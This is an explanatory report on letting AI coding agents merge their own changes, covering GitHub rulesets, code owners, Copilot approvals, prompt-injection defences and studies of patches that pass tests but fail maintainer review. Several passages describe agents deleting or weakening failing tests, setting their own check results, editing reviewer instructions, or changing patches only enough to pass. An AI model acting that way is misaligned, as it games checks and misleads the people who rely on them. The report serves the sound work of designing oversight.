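# AI coding agents that take up issues and merge their own changes: automatic merging, test gates and human review of sensitive code

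## How an issue becomes a merged change, and where people used to decide

An AI coding agent is a program built around a large language model that reads code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it finishes a task or gives up. Programmers first used such agents while watching each step. By June 2025, when a technologist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks wrote *Autonomous coding agents* (2025), OpenAI, Google and others had released agents that work through a whole task unattended and return a finished change. Some teams have since begun letting agents pick up bug reports, write the fixes and merge them into the team's shared code without anyone reading the result, as long as the automated tests pass and the change doesn't touch sensitive code.

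### One bug on its way to users

The Thoughtworks article follows a small bug in an internal application called Haiven, which displayed the stored category name "client-research" as "Client-Research" where a user would expect "Client Research". A team without agents would fix such a bug roughly as follows.

Somebody reports a bug or requests work by writing an issue in a shared list called a tracker. A colleague labels the issue (for example, as "bug" or "low priority") and assigns it to a developer. The developer copies the main branch, the shared version of the code from which the team makes its releases, and changes a few lines in the copy. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main branch. This starts continuous integration (CI), the automated builds, tests and scans that run on every proposed change. Once all the required checks pass, the pull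 request is "green".

Next, a second developer reads the changed lines, perhaps asks for a revision, and records an approval, which the platform stores under the reviewer's account. Most code-hosting platforms offer branch protection, rules that block a merge until the required checks and approvals are present. The merge adds the pull request's changes to the main branch. Deployment, which releases the new version to users, may follow minutes or weeks later. If the change causes problems, the team can revert it by undoing the merge. A failure that affects the running service or its users is called a production incident. Researchers often count reverts as a rough sign of bad changes, though teams repair many bad changes with a further fix instead of reverting them.

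The Thoughtworks author gave the label bug to three agents, in six runs. In the run that the article logs in full, OpenAI's Codex found an existing function that did nearly what was needed, extended it to handle hyphens and added a test. It could not run the test suite in its remote environment and opened the pull request anyway, with two older tests now failing. CI catches that kind of mistake. But in four of the six runs, the agent missed the existing function and wrote a duplicate, which no ordinary test would flag. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but tests still miss some problems that can only be found by reading the code.

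### Four decisions

People make four separate decisions along this route, even if in a small team one person makes them all in an afternoon.

One decision is which issues an agent may take. The label bug is small and easy to check, unlike a redesign of the login system. The choice also matters for security, because anyone can write an issue on a public project, and its text may contain a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that an AI agent wrongly treats as instructions.

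Another decision is whether the patch makes the requested change without breaking anything else. CI checks part of this, and a human reviewer has traditionally judged the rest. In an automated pipeline, one AI agent (the author agent) writes the change, and another (the reviewer agent) may comment on it, approve it or block it.

A person must approve even a correct patch if it touches the critical path, which is code where a mistake could do serious damage, such as login, payments, personal data and infrastructure. The critical path should also include the tests and the merge rules, because, as GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns, some agents remove tests or skip checks when they cannot get CI to pass. Auto-merge means that the system merges a pull request without further human action once stated conditions are met. Those conditions can include human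 approval, so auto-merge does not by itself remove review.

The last step is release. In GitLab's *chore: enable renovate automerge*, a change to one of the company's own tools, an engineer argued that automatic merging was acceptable because nothing would reach production without a further step in other projects. Where every merge deploys immediately, only the checks before the merge can keep a bad change out of production.

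### What human review has been for

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal code inspections, in which a group met at length to go through a program line by line. Modern review is lighter, with a colleague reading the change in a web page or an editor and leaving comments. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, the classic study of its purposes, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, most of them small slips of logic. Twice as many comments concerned readability, unused code and similar matters as concerned defects, and only five concerned security. The number of comments is a poor measure of their worth, since one of those five might have prevented a break-in. Still, the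 gap between motive and outcome is wide, and Bacchelli and Bird traced it to the difficulty of understanding the code. Reviewers found it hard to work out what a change was for, and 91% of the programmers took longer over files they did not know.

The same study found that code review also served purposes that had little to do with bugs. All but one of the 17 developers interviewed used review to learn, as authors or as readers. Managers wanted the team to know what direction the code was taking, and wanted to prevent anyone from changing it in secret.

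Review also makes people answerable to one another. Alami et al. (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, found that engineers reviewing each other's work treated quality as a shared obligation. When a language model did the reviewing, the engineers still felt responsible, but only to their own standards.

Separation of duties is a security principle that applies however good a change's author is. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, says that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, whoever prepares a paycheck should not also authorise it. In software, whoever writes a change cannot be its only approver, so a thief with one stolen account still needs a second person to approve a change. It is far from clear whether two agents that run on the same model count as two parties.

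In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now serve all four goals of review better and at lower cost: finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware. Monperrus adds that people who must review agents' code end up approving whatever looks plausible. The Microsoft figures give some support to the claim about defects. But the four goals omit separation of duties, and Monperrus concedes that a reviewer agent from the same model family may share the author agent's blind spots. The paper also leaves much of the critical path to people, keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code where the law requires a named person.

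### Cheap writing, slow reading

One developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning, according to GitHub, and each may end in a pull request that somebody has to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on review at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. From early 2025 to April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

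Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. The researchers treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because the revert rate doesn't capture incidents or slow decay, and a growing volume of changes dilutes it.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, where the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 60% of those asked had seen oversized pull requests more often and 13% less often. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Respondents also reported that authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. Developers who used AI to help them review said their reviews were better and faster, but they had no less trouble keeping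 up with the volume.

When an agent writes a change, reviewers also lose the shortcut of knowing the author. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that reviewers can learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses over the years, whereas a model's are uneven and hard to predict. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues now reviews every pull request as closely as they would an intern's.

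Reviewers may become less attentive to agents' pull requests with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed them. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%, while approvals of human-written changes in the same projects declined. By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review became more common. In their sample of public projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human-written level of about 14% by early 2026. Both results can be true if more changes get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely. The second study's comparison with human-written changes can also reverse depending on whether the developer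 who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

### The forerunner: dependency bots

Merging changes without human review predates coding agents. Most programs rely on outside libraries, called dependencies, whose makers keep publishing new versions. In the 2010s bots began to open pull requests that did little more than raise a version number. Developers distrusted them at first. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) summarises research which found that developers merged only 32% of the pull requests from an early bot, Greenkeeper. Two successors, Renovate and Dependabot, appeared in 2017, and GitHub bought Dependabot in 2019.

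Merging automatically when CI passes became a routine setting for such bots. Renovate's documentation recommends it for any update that a developer would merge without reading the details. For projects that require an approval, it points to helper apps that approve the bot's pull requests, which satisfies the rule without anyone reviewing the change. The practice is still spreading. According to the University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot*, the default since August 2026 has been to automerge minor updates as well as the smallest ones, and teams should choose a level based on how much they trust their own CI.

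A version bump is much easier to judge than a patch that an agent writes from an issue. Under the common numbering convention, only a change in the first number of the version should break existing uses. Thousands of other projects may be making the same jump, and Dependabot can show what share of their CI runs passed, although He and colleagues found these scores too scarce to help much. Most importantly, a version bump should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, which its existing tests check. A patch for an issue is a one-off that is meant to change behaviour, so the old tests cannot show that the new behaviour is what the reporter wanted, and the agent that wrote the patch may have written the new test too.

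### Two ways for a gate to fail

Even for version bumps, CI can let a bad change through or hold back a good one, as any gate can. Breaking updates slip through because projects often have weak tests for the libraries they use, according to earlier research cited in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024). Greenkeeper's warnings, meanwhile, were often false alarms caused by faults in a project's CI.

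In an invented example, a team receives 1,000 pull requests a month that pass their automated checks, and 50 of them are bad. A risk score, a number or class that estimates how likely a change is to cause harm, sorts them into low, medium and high classes. The low class holds 594 good changes and 6 bad ones, the medium class 284 good and 16 bad, and the high class 72 good and 28 bad. A person needs 15 minutes to read one change.

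| What the system merges unread | Bad changes let through | Good changes held back | Hours of human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low class only | 6 | 356 | 100 |
| Low and medium classes | 22 | 72 | 25 |

Moving the threshold saves 75 hours of reading and lets 16 more bad changes past the gate. That trade is worthwhile if a bad change means a misspelt label but not if it means a double payment, so teams set a stricter rule for the critical path.

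The table also assumes that human reviewers catch every bad change they read. If they catch only half, the strict setting lets a total of 28 bad changes into the main branch and the loose setting lets in 36. If the lighter load under the loose setting helps people read more carefully and catch three quarters, that setting lets in 29, almost the same as the strict one, with a quarter of the reading. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well people review the changes sent to them, and a threshold cannot fix poor review. Only better information, from stronger tests or a more accurate score, reduces both errors at once.

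The nine cases below were chosen because their public records show who decides that a change is safe, what triggers human review and what happens after the merge. Most accounts of company pipelines come from the companies themselves, so the selection favours teams that had something they were willing to publish.

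## GitHub: from a labelled issue to an automatic merge

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, supplies most of the parts a team needs to let agents merge their own changes. It keeps each project in a repository, which holds the files and their history. GitHub Actions, its automation service, runs scripts called workflows in response to events in a repository, such as a new issue. Teams have long used workflows for CI and can now use them to run agents. GitHub's own AI tools are called Copilot. The Copilot cloud agent writes changes, and Copilot code review examines them. GitHub's documentation is a good guide to what each setting does but contains little evidence on how well a whole pipeline performs.

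### Sorting issues and starting an agent

An agent can do the first pass of triage, the sorting of new issues. In a sample workflow from GitHub Next, the company's research group, an agent reads each new issue and may add up to two labels from a fixed list of five. A bug report with error messages and steps to reproduce the fault gets the label "bug". If important details are missing, the agent also adds "needs-info".

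An issue suits an author agent if its scope is narrow, someone can reproduce the fault and a test can check the result. "The basket ignores a discount code when it holds only one item" meets all three conditions, because a developer can see the fault in a minute and write a test for it, while "Customers find the checkout confusing" meets none. GitHub also recommends telling the agent which files probably need changing. Its guide for reviewers advises asking for a smaller pull request when nobody can describe its purpose in one sentence, and requiring a new test that fails on the old code. Both rules of thumb work just as well for judging an issue before any code exists. If nobody can think of such a test for an issue, it should probably go to a person.

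A team can start an agent in several ways. The simplest is to assign the issue to Copilot from the same menu used to assign it to a colleague. Copilot then receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, along with any extra instructions. According to GitHub, it doesn't see comments added later. Only people with write access to the repository can start Copilot, and GitHub doesn't show it comments written by anyone else.

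Automations remove the need to assign each issue by hand. GitHub introduced them in June for runs on a schedule or in response to a new issue or pull request (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026), and since August a comment can also start one (*Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026). An automation's creator writes the instructions and chooses the tools that the agent may use, such as opening a pull request or changing labels. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, they work only in private and internal repositories. Only the creator can see an automation, although the repository's administrators can see the sessions it starts. Automations are also stored outside the repository's files, so nobody reviews changes to their instructions in a pull request.

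Agentic workflows are more open to inspection. A team describes the agent's task in a file in the repository, and GitHub's tool compiles the file into an Actions workflow with fixed permissions. GitHub supports Copilot, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity as the agent. Adding a label is one of the events that can start such a workflow, according to KDnuggets' *Getting Started with GitHub Agentic Workflows*. Teams usually use this trigger for rules like "when someone adds the label 'agent-ok', have an agent fix the issue".

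### Why a label is an authorisation

Labels were originally for sorting issues, and GitHub's permissions still reflect that. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, the Triage role lets a person apply labels and close issues, but approving a pull request, merging it or turning on auto-merge requires the more powerful Write role. If a label starts an agent whose changes merge automatically once the tests pass, adding the label is the last human decision about that change. Someone with only the Triage role could then trigger a merge they aren't allowed to perform themselves.

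By default, only people with the Write role or higher can trigger agentic workflows, according to the copy of GitHub's instructions in Libre-Chip's *GitHub Agentic Workflows*. An ordinary Actions workflow has no such check, so a team that writes one must add the check itself.

Even when the right person adds it, a label is weaker than an approval. That person adds it before any patch exists, so they are authorising whatever patch passes the gates.

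### The rules in front of the main branch

Rulesets are GitHub's newer form of branch protection. An administrator writes them and can list accounts that may bypass them. Copilot has to obey rulesets just as human developers do, but an agent whose account is on the bypass list could ignore all the rules.

The most familiar rule requires certain checks to pass. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, any person or program with write permission can set the result of any check, so an agent with that permission could mark its own tests as passed. An administrator can prevent this by naming the one app whose results count. Other rules block a merge if a security scan finds a serious problem, or if test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) drops by more than a set amount. The coverage rule, still in preview, offers some protection against an agent that deletes failing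 tests.

Approval rules set how many reviewers must accept a change, and can also specify which ones. A file named CODEOWNERS matches paths in the repository to people or teams. When a pull request changes a file in a path that has an owner, GitHub asks the owner for a review, and a ruleset can require the owner's approval. Administrators can also assign paths to up to 15 teams directly in the ruleset and set the number of approvals required from each team.

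If the author agent adds a commit (a saved set of edits) after a reviewer approves its pull request, the reviewer has not seen the new lines. A ruleset can dismiss old approvals whenever the proposed changes differ from what the reviewer accepted. A less strict option keeps old approvals but requires an approval from someone other than whoever pushed last. GitHub recommends dismissal for teams worried that someone might slip unapproved code into an approved pull request.

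Once these rules are in place, someone with write permission can turn on auto-merge for a pull request. If the rules require only checks, the pull request then merges when those checks pass.

Two pull requests that pass their tests separately can still break the main branch when both are merged. Suppose one renames a function and the other, written at the same time, calls the function by its old name. GitHub's "loose" setting allows both to merge. The "strict" setting requires each pull request to include the latest main branch before it merges, but this takes more CI runs. With 20 pull requests waiting, a team that updates all the remaining ones after every merge needs 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 extra runs. Updating only the next in line cuts that to 19, but then merges happen no faster than one per CI run.

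A merge queue automates this work. For each pull request, GitHub creates a temporary branch that combines the main branch, the pull requests ahead in the queue and the new one, then runs the required checks on it. It can test several combinations at once. If one fails, GitHub removes the pull request that caused the failure and retests those behind it. Agents make a queue more useful because they can produce many pull requests in the same hour.

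### Copilot's approvals

Until September 2026, Copilot could comment on pull requests but not approve them. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced a preview feature that lets Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default. An enterprise can keep it off everywhere or leave the decision to its organisations. An organisation can turn it on or off for all repositories, enable it for selected ones or let repository administrators decide. Repository administrators can also restrict Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, such as documentation. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

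A month earlier, GitHub had extended Copilot's full reviews to pull requests from the Copilot cloud agent. Together, the two changes appear to let one Copilot product approve what another has written. The cloud agent still cannot merge, so a person has to, but that person may rely on the approval instead of reading the code.

How much such an approval is worth depends on how many faults Copilot misses. GitHub published figures on 30 November 2026, in a post that Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) carries in full. They cover three levels of review, each of which combines several reviewer agents:

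| Level | Real issues found | Findings that were real | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 57% | 69% | $0.19 | 3.8 minutes |
| Balanced | 61% | 75% | $1.18 | 3.9 minutes |
| Max | 67% | 73% | $7.90 | 12.4 minutes |

Even the most expensive review missed a third of the known issues. The true share is probably higher, because GitHub estimated the total from issues that Copilot, other agents or people had noticed, and some faults may have escaped them all. Human reviewers also miss many issues, but these figures don't compare them with Copilot. The figures also cover only comments, and a team deciding whether to count Copilot's approval would need to know how often the changes it approved later caused trouble.

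The same post is relevant to whether two agents can count as two parties. If one reviewer has a 60% chance of finding a bug, two independent reviewers have a 1 − 0.4² = 84% chance that at least one finds it, and three have about 94%. But repeated runs of one model are not independent, because they tend to miss the same bugs. GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run. Combining an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one, at the same $3 per pull request, raised the share of critical bugs caught on GitHub's own benchmark from 61.3% to 66.2%. A second model family therefore helps, but by less than one might expect from the formula for independent reviewers.

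Copilot's reviews have another weakness that a team can fix with its settings. Copilot reads a repository's instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md, from the branch under review. This makes it easy to try out new instructions, but the agent that wrote the code could also change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. A team that counts Copilot's approvals should therefore require a person to approve any change to those files. GitHub recommends giving them code owners. The CODEOWNERS file doesn't have this problem, because GitHub reads it from the branch that the pull request would merge into.

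### A worked configuration

Consider an invented company that runs a web shop from a public repository. It wants an agent to fix any issue with the label "agent-ok". Changes to documentation and the user interface should merge on green, while changes to login, payments, database migrations (scripts that alter stored data), tests or workflow files need a named person. Its CODEOWNERS file looks like this:

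```
*                  @kim @robin
/docs/
/web/ui/
/src/login/        @amara
/src/payments/     @amara @jonas
/db/migrations/    @jonas
tests/             @robin
*.test.js          @robin
/.github/          @robin
```

If several lines match a file, the last one applies. The first line covers every file in the repository, and the next two remove the owners of documentation and interface files. Anything the team forgot to list, such as a build script or AGENTS.md, therefore still needs a review from Kim or Robin. The last line protects the workflow files and CODEOWNERS itself, which the team keeps in the same folder. GitHub's *About code owners* stresses the need to protect CODEOWNERS, since anyone who can change it without review can exempt themselves from its rules.

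The ruleset for the main branch sets the general approval requirement to zero but requires approval from code owners. The build, tests and a security scan must pass, and the ruleset accepts their results only from the company's CI app. It also dismisses old approvals and uses a merge queue. A short script that doesn't use a language model turns on auto-merge for the agent's pull requests.

The company runs its author agent through an agentic workflow because the Copilot cloud agent would need a person at several points. The Copilot agent cannot mark its draft pull requests as ready for review, and by default CI workflows don't run on them until someone with write access clicks a button. Even for agentic workflows, GitHub advises teams to review the generated changes before merging, so merging automatically once checks pass goes beyond what it recommends.

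A customer reports that a heading on the delivery page is misspelt as "Shiping address". The triage agent labels the issue "bug". Kim reads it, sees that the fix is a single word and adds the label "agent-ok", which is the only human decision in the process. The author agent corrects a file in `/web/ui/`, and a separate job opens the pull request. The required checks pass, and no changed file has an owner, so the pull request joins the queue. GitHub tests it together with the changes ahead of it and merges it.

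Another customer ticks "stay signed in" but has to sign in again after half an hour. Kim reproduces the fault and adds the same label. This time the agent edits `/src/login/session.js` and adds a test, and the CI checks pass. GitHub asks Amara to review the login code and Robin to review the test, and auto-merge waits for both to approve.

Robin approves the patch, but Amara notices that it keeps everyone signed in for 30 days, including people on shared computers who left the box unticked. The new test covers only customers who ticked the box, so it passes. Amara requests a change and the agent pushes a new commit, which cancels Robin's approval. CI runs again, both approve the corrected version, and the queue merges it.

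Kim started this change but did not approve it. For the Copilot cloud agent, GitHub enforces that separation by refusing an approval from whoever requested the work. In the shop's pipeline, the pull request belongs to the workflow's account, so the team itself has to make sure that the person who requests a change doesn't approve it. GitHub also records only which account approved a change, and the Bashi AI case shows that the account's owner may not have given the approval.

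A good bug fix comes with a new test, and under this configuration every new test needs Robin's approval. Only changes that need no new test, such as the spelling correction, merge unattended. The team could create a folder without an owner for new interface tests, and add a check that fails if a pull request edits or deletes a test already there. More fixes would then merge automatically once the checks pass, but nobody would read the tests that the agent wrote to judge its own work.

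### Where a list of paths fails

A file's path is a rough guide to what depends on it. Suppose the shop sells screws at €0.125 each, and a customer complains that prices should have two decimal places. This looks like a display problem, so Kim adds the "agent-ok" label to the issue. The agent finds a small function in `/web/ui/format.js` that returns an item's price, and makes it round to the nearest cent. The change merges automatically once the checks pass, and the page now shows €0.13.

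But the payment code uses the same function to work out what to charge. An order of 1,000 screws used to cost €125 and now costs €130. The payment tests still pass, because every item in them has a price in whole cents. No file in `/src/payments/` changed, so GitHub didn't ask Amara or Jonas to review the change.

The simplest remedy is a check that prevents code on the critical path from using anything in folders where changes merge without human review. The price function would then have to move to a folder with an owner. Another check could trace which files use the changed file, directly or indirectly, and require human review if any of them is sensitive. In a tightly connected codebase, though, this could require review for most changes. Neither check would detect a dependency between two parts of a program that share only a database table or a setting.

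A reviewer agent can look beyond the changed files, as an example in GitHub's post on Copilot review shows. One of three reviewers wrongly warned that a missing product would crash a page, when a file outside the pull request already handled that case. Unchanged code also mattered in the shop, where the payment code made an otherwise harmless edit costly. An agent that searched for uses of the price function might well catch that error, but the figures above are a reason not to count on it.

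Documentation can be sensitive too. One of GitHub's sample instructions tells Copilot to apply the checks in a security checklist, which is an ordinary text file. If the shop kept its checklist in `/docs/`, an agent could weaken later security reviews by editing the checklist without any person reading the change.

Errors in the CODEOWNERS file can also leave code without an owner. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax and treats paths as case-sensitive. If a line names only someone who has left the company or lost write access, GitHub assigns no owner from it, so Robin's departure could leave the tests and workflow files without a required reviewer. Naming two people on a line reduces that risk, though either person's approval is then enough. GitHub lists the file's errors through its API, and a team can use that list to build a required check.

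### Issues written by strangers

No known filter stops every prompt injection, so defences for agents that read public issues aim to limit what a misled agent can do. GitHub says an agent is most dangerous when it has private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out.

Agentic workflows are designed to break up that combination. *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub's account of their security design, assumes that the agent will try to do things it shouldn't. The agent can read the repository but cannot write to it, and it reaches the internet only through a firewall with a list of permitted addresses. It holds no passwords or access keys, because a separate program adds the key when the agent contacts its language model. When the agent wants to add a label or open a pull request, it files a request. After the agent has stopped, other jobs check that the workflow allows this kind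 of action, enforce a limit on the number of actions and remove secrets and unwanted content. A job with write permission then carries out what remains. The system also logs network traffic and tool use so the team can reconstruct what happened.

The web shop's most important restriction is that the triage agent can add only harmless labels such as "bug" and "question", not "agent-ok", which starts the author agent. If it could add that label too, a stranger's text might trigger a code change with nobody involved. Kim's confirmation prevents this, provided that Kim and the author agent read the same text. GitHub removes invisible characters and hidden comments from the text it gives its cloud agent. The shop's workflow should also give the agent the issue as it stood when Kim read it, because the customer can edit it afterwards.

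A team can also filter text by who wrote it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* ranks content by trust, with merged work at the top, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, and finally from newcomers with no history. A workflow can ignore everything below a chosen level. Excluding newcomers works poorly for triage, because their bug reports are often the ones that need sorting. It suits the author agent better, because that agent only needs to read issues that a maintainer has endorsed. In a private repository everything counts as trusted, so a customer's email that an employee pastes into an issue passes the filter.

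None of this prevents a misled agent from writing a bad patch that looks reasonable. For documentation and interface changes in the shop, CI is the only check on such a patch before it reaches the main branch. The company could close most of that gap by adding a required check that looks up who wrote the original issue and requires human approval if that person lacks write access. The spelling correction would then need a brief review by a second person.

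## What passing tests show: AI patches judged by project maintainers

In the web shop's pipeline, a change to the user interface merges as soon as it passes CI. The risk depends on how many of the agent's passing changes are bad. Researchers have studied this with benchmarks, which are sets of past programming tasks with an automatic grader. They compared the grader's results with the judgement of people who maintain the code.

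The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the rest already pass and should keep passing. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified.

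### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 agent patches as they would any other pull request. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had produced the patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from a model.

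The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Maintainers turned down between half and two-thirds of the agent patches that passed the tests, depending on the model. With the adjustment, they would still have turned down about half.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or contained a bug, some broke other code, and some were only poorly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without working. With Claude Opus 4, more of the complaints were only about quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved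 on quality too. The type of failure matters for auto-merge because a patch that doesn't work affects users at once, while clumsy code mostly slows down the next person to edit it.

Overly strict reviewing does not seem to explain the gap. When METR repeated the analysis, counting any patch that maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the agents' scores were again roughly half their scores based on the tests.

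The study's conditions differed from a real pipeline in ways that could make its figure of one half too high or too low. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the maintainers had no CI to consult, although a project's usual style checks would have caught some of the clumsy code. The models are also old by now, so the figure probably overstates the problem for current agents. However, the benchmark's tests were unusually good, because people had written them for the issue that the agent was fixing. A new issue has no such tests until someone writes them, and often the agent that writes the fix also writes the tests.

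### Tests that reject good patches

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, though the audit covered only problems where flaws seemed likely.

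In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct patch doesn't need. One test file for the Python tool pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned, so the tests crashed on any correct patch that used a different name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked features that the issue didn't mention. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, but the benchmark gave agents the description of only one and tested all three.

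OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. Models are less likely to have been trained on a team's private code, so scores on public benchmarks are a poor guide to how an agent will do on that code.

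OpenAI's audit seems to clash with METR's study, which assumed that a patch failing the tests would also fail human review. When maintainers in METR's study checked 31 failing patches, they found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only 1 of 27 issues. But the true rate could be much higher because the sample was small, and OpenAI had selected the problems most likely to have bad tests. If wrongful rejections are more common than METR assumed, the agents' overall merge rates were higher than METR reported, but its finding about patches that passed the tests would not change.

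OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. This time the auditors also looked for tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. When AI agents checked the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, the figure was 4.1%.

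### FrontierCode: grading whether a patch is fit to merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a benchmark that measures what a maintainer would accept. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote the original 150 tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

These maintainers turned their standards into criteria that software can apply, so they do not read every patch that an agent submits. Hidden tests check the patch's behaviour, the project's own tools check that it builds and follows the style rules, and another check limits which files it may touch and how much it may change. A language model judges readability and design. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed any one of them. Such a patch scores zero,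 and any other patch earns a weighted share of the available points.

One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each multi-line warning. The maintainer had decided that this flaw should block a merge. Another maintainer might have accepted the patch with a comment, so whether a patch counts as mergeable depends on the maintainer.

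Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning that the agent meets requirements a good developer would infer. If an issue reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*.

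That score is an average of points, so it can be lower than the share of patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that misses a blocker gets zero and no patch can earn more than full marks, so at least 49.1% of Fable's patches must have cleared every blocker. If those patches earned 80% of the points on average, the share would be about 61%. A team also can't use the score to work out how many patches that pass the tests are bad, because a patch that fails the tests gets zero and so does one that passes them but breaks a design rule. The tasks are also deliberately hard, while a careful team gives its agent easy issues.

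The benchmark is more useful for comparing agents. Grok 4.7 was 7 points behind Opus 5.5 on the previous version and is 17 behind on the new one. A team that switched to a cheaper author agent could therefore merge many more flawed changes, even if its CI stayed the same. However, Cognition sells a coding agent and doesn't plan to publish the tasks. Withholding them keeps the answers out of models' training data, but outsiders can't check whether the criteria are reasonable.

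### How much a green result is worth

The share of passing patches that are sound depends on the quality of both the patches and the tests. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of an agent's patches are sound, and that 95% of the sound patches and 40% of the unsound ones pass the tests. Out of 1,000 patches, 665 of the 700 sound ones pass, as do 120 of the 300 unsound ones. Of the 785 patches that pass, about 85% are sound, up from 70% before testing, but roughly one in seven is still unsound.

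| Change to the example | Green patches | Unsound patches among them | Sound share of green patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 785 | 120 | 85% |
| Tests pass every sound patch | 820 | 120 | 85% |
| Tests pass only 20% of unsound patches | 725 | 60 | 92% |
| 90% of patches are sound to begin with | 895 | 40 | 96% |

Removing false alarms saves time but barely affects the risk. Better tests reduce the risk considerably, and so does giving the agent easier issues, which takes no extra computing.

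The example leaves out what happens to the 215 patches that fail. Agents usually keep working until the tests pass. Suppose they do so for all 215. The 35 sound patches stay sound, and of the 180 unsound ones, the agents properly repair 90 and change the other 90 only enough to pass. All 1,000 patches now pass, but only 790 are sound. The share of passing patches that are sound has dropped from 85% to 79%, because the agents used the tests as a target, which made passing them weaker evidence that a patch is sound.

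### Why bad changes turn green

The most common reason is probably that no test covers the faulty behaviour, as with the web shop's rounding error. A bug that an agent fixes in one place but leaves in another is even harder to catch, because the tests for the second place have presumably been passing all along.

An agent that misunderstands an issue will often write a test with the same misunderstanding. The test then passes even though the code is wrong, as happened with the shop's "stay signed in" fix.

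Agents also weaken existing tests. The crudest way is to delete a failing test, but an agent can also make the test accept a wider range of answers or change the expected result to whatever the new code produces. Such edits are sometimes legitimate, so a rule against all of them would block good work. For example, correcting a misspelt heading means correcting any test that expects the old spelling, and an agent may have good reason to change an overly strict test like the one for pylint. Meta's pipeline, covered in the next section, excludes test-related automation.

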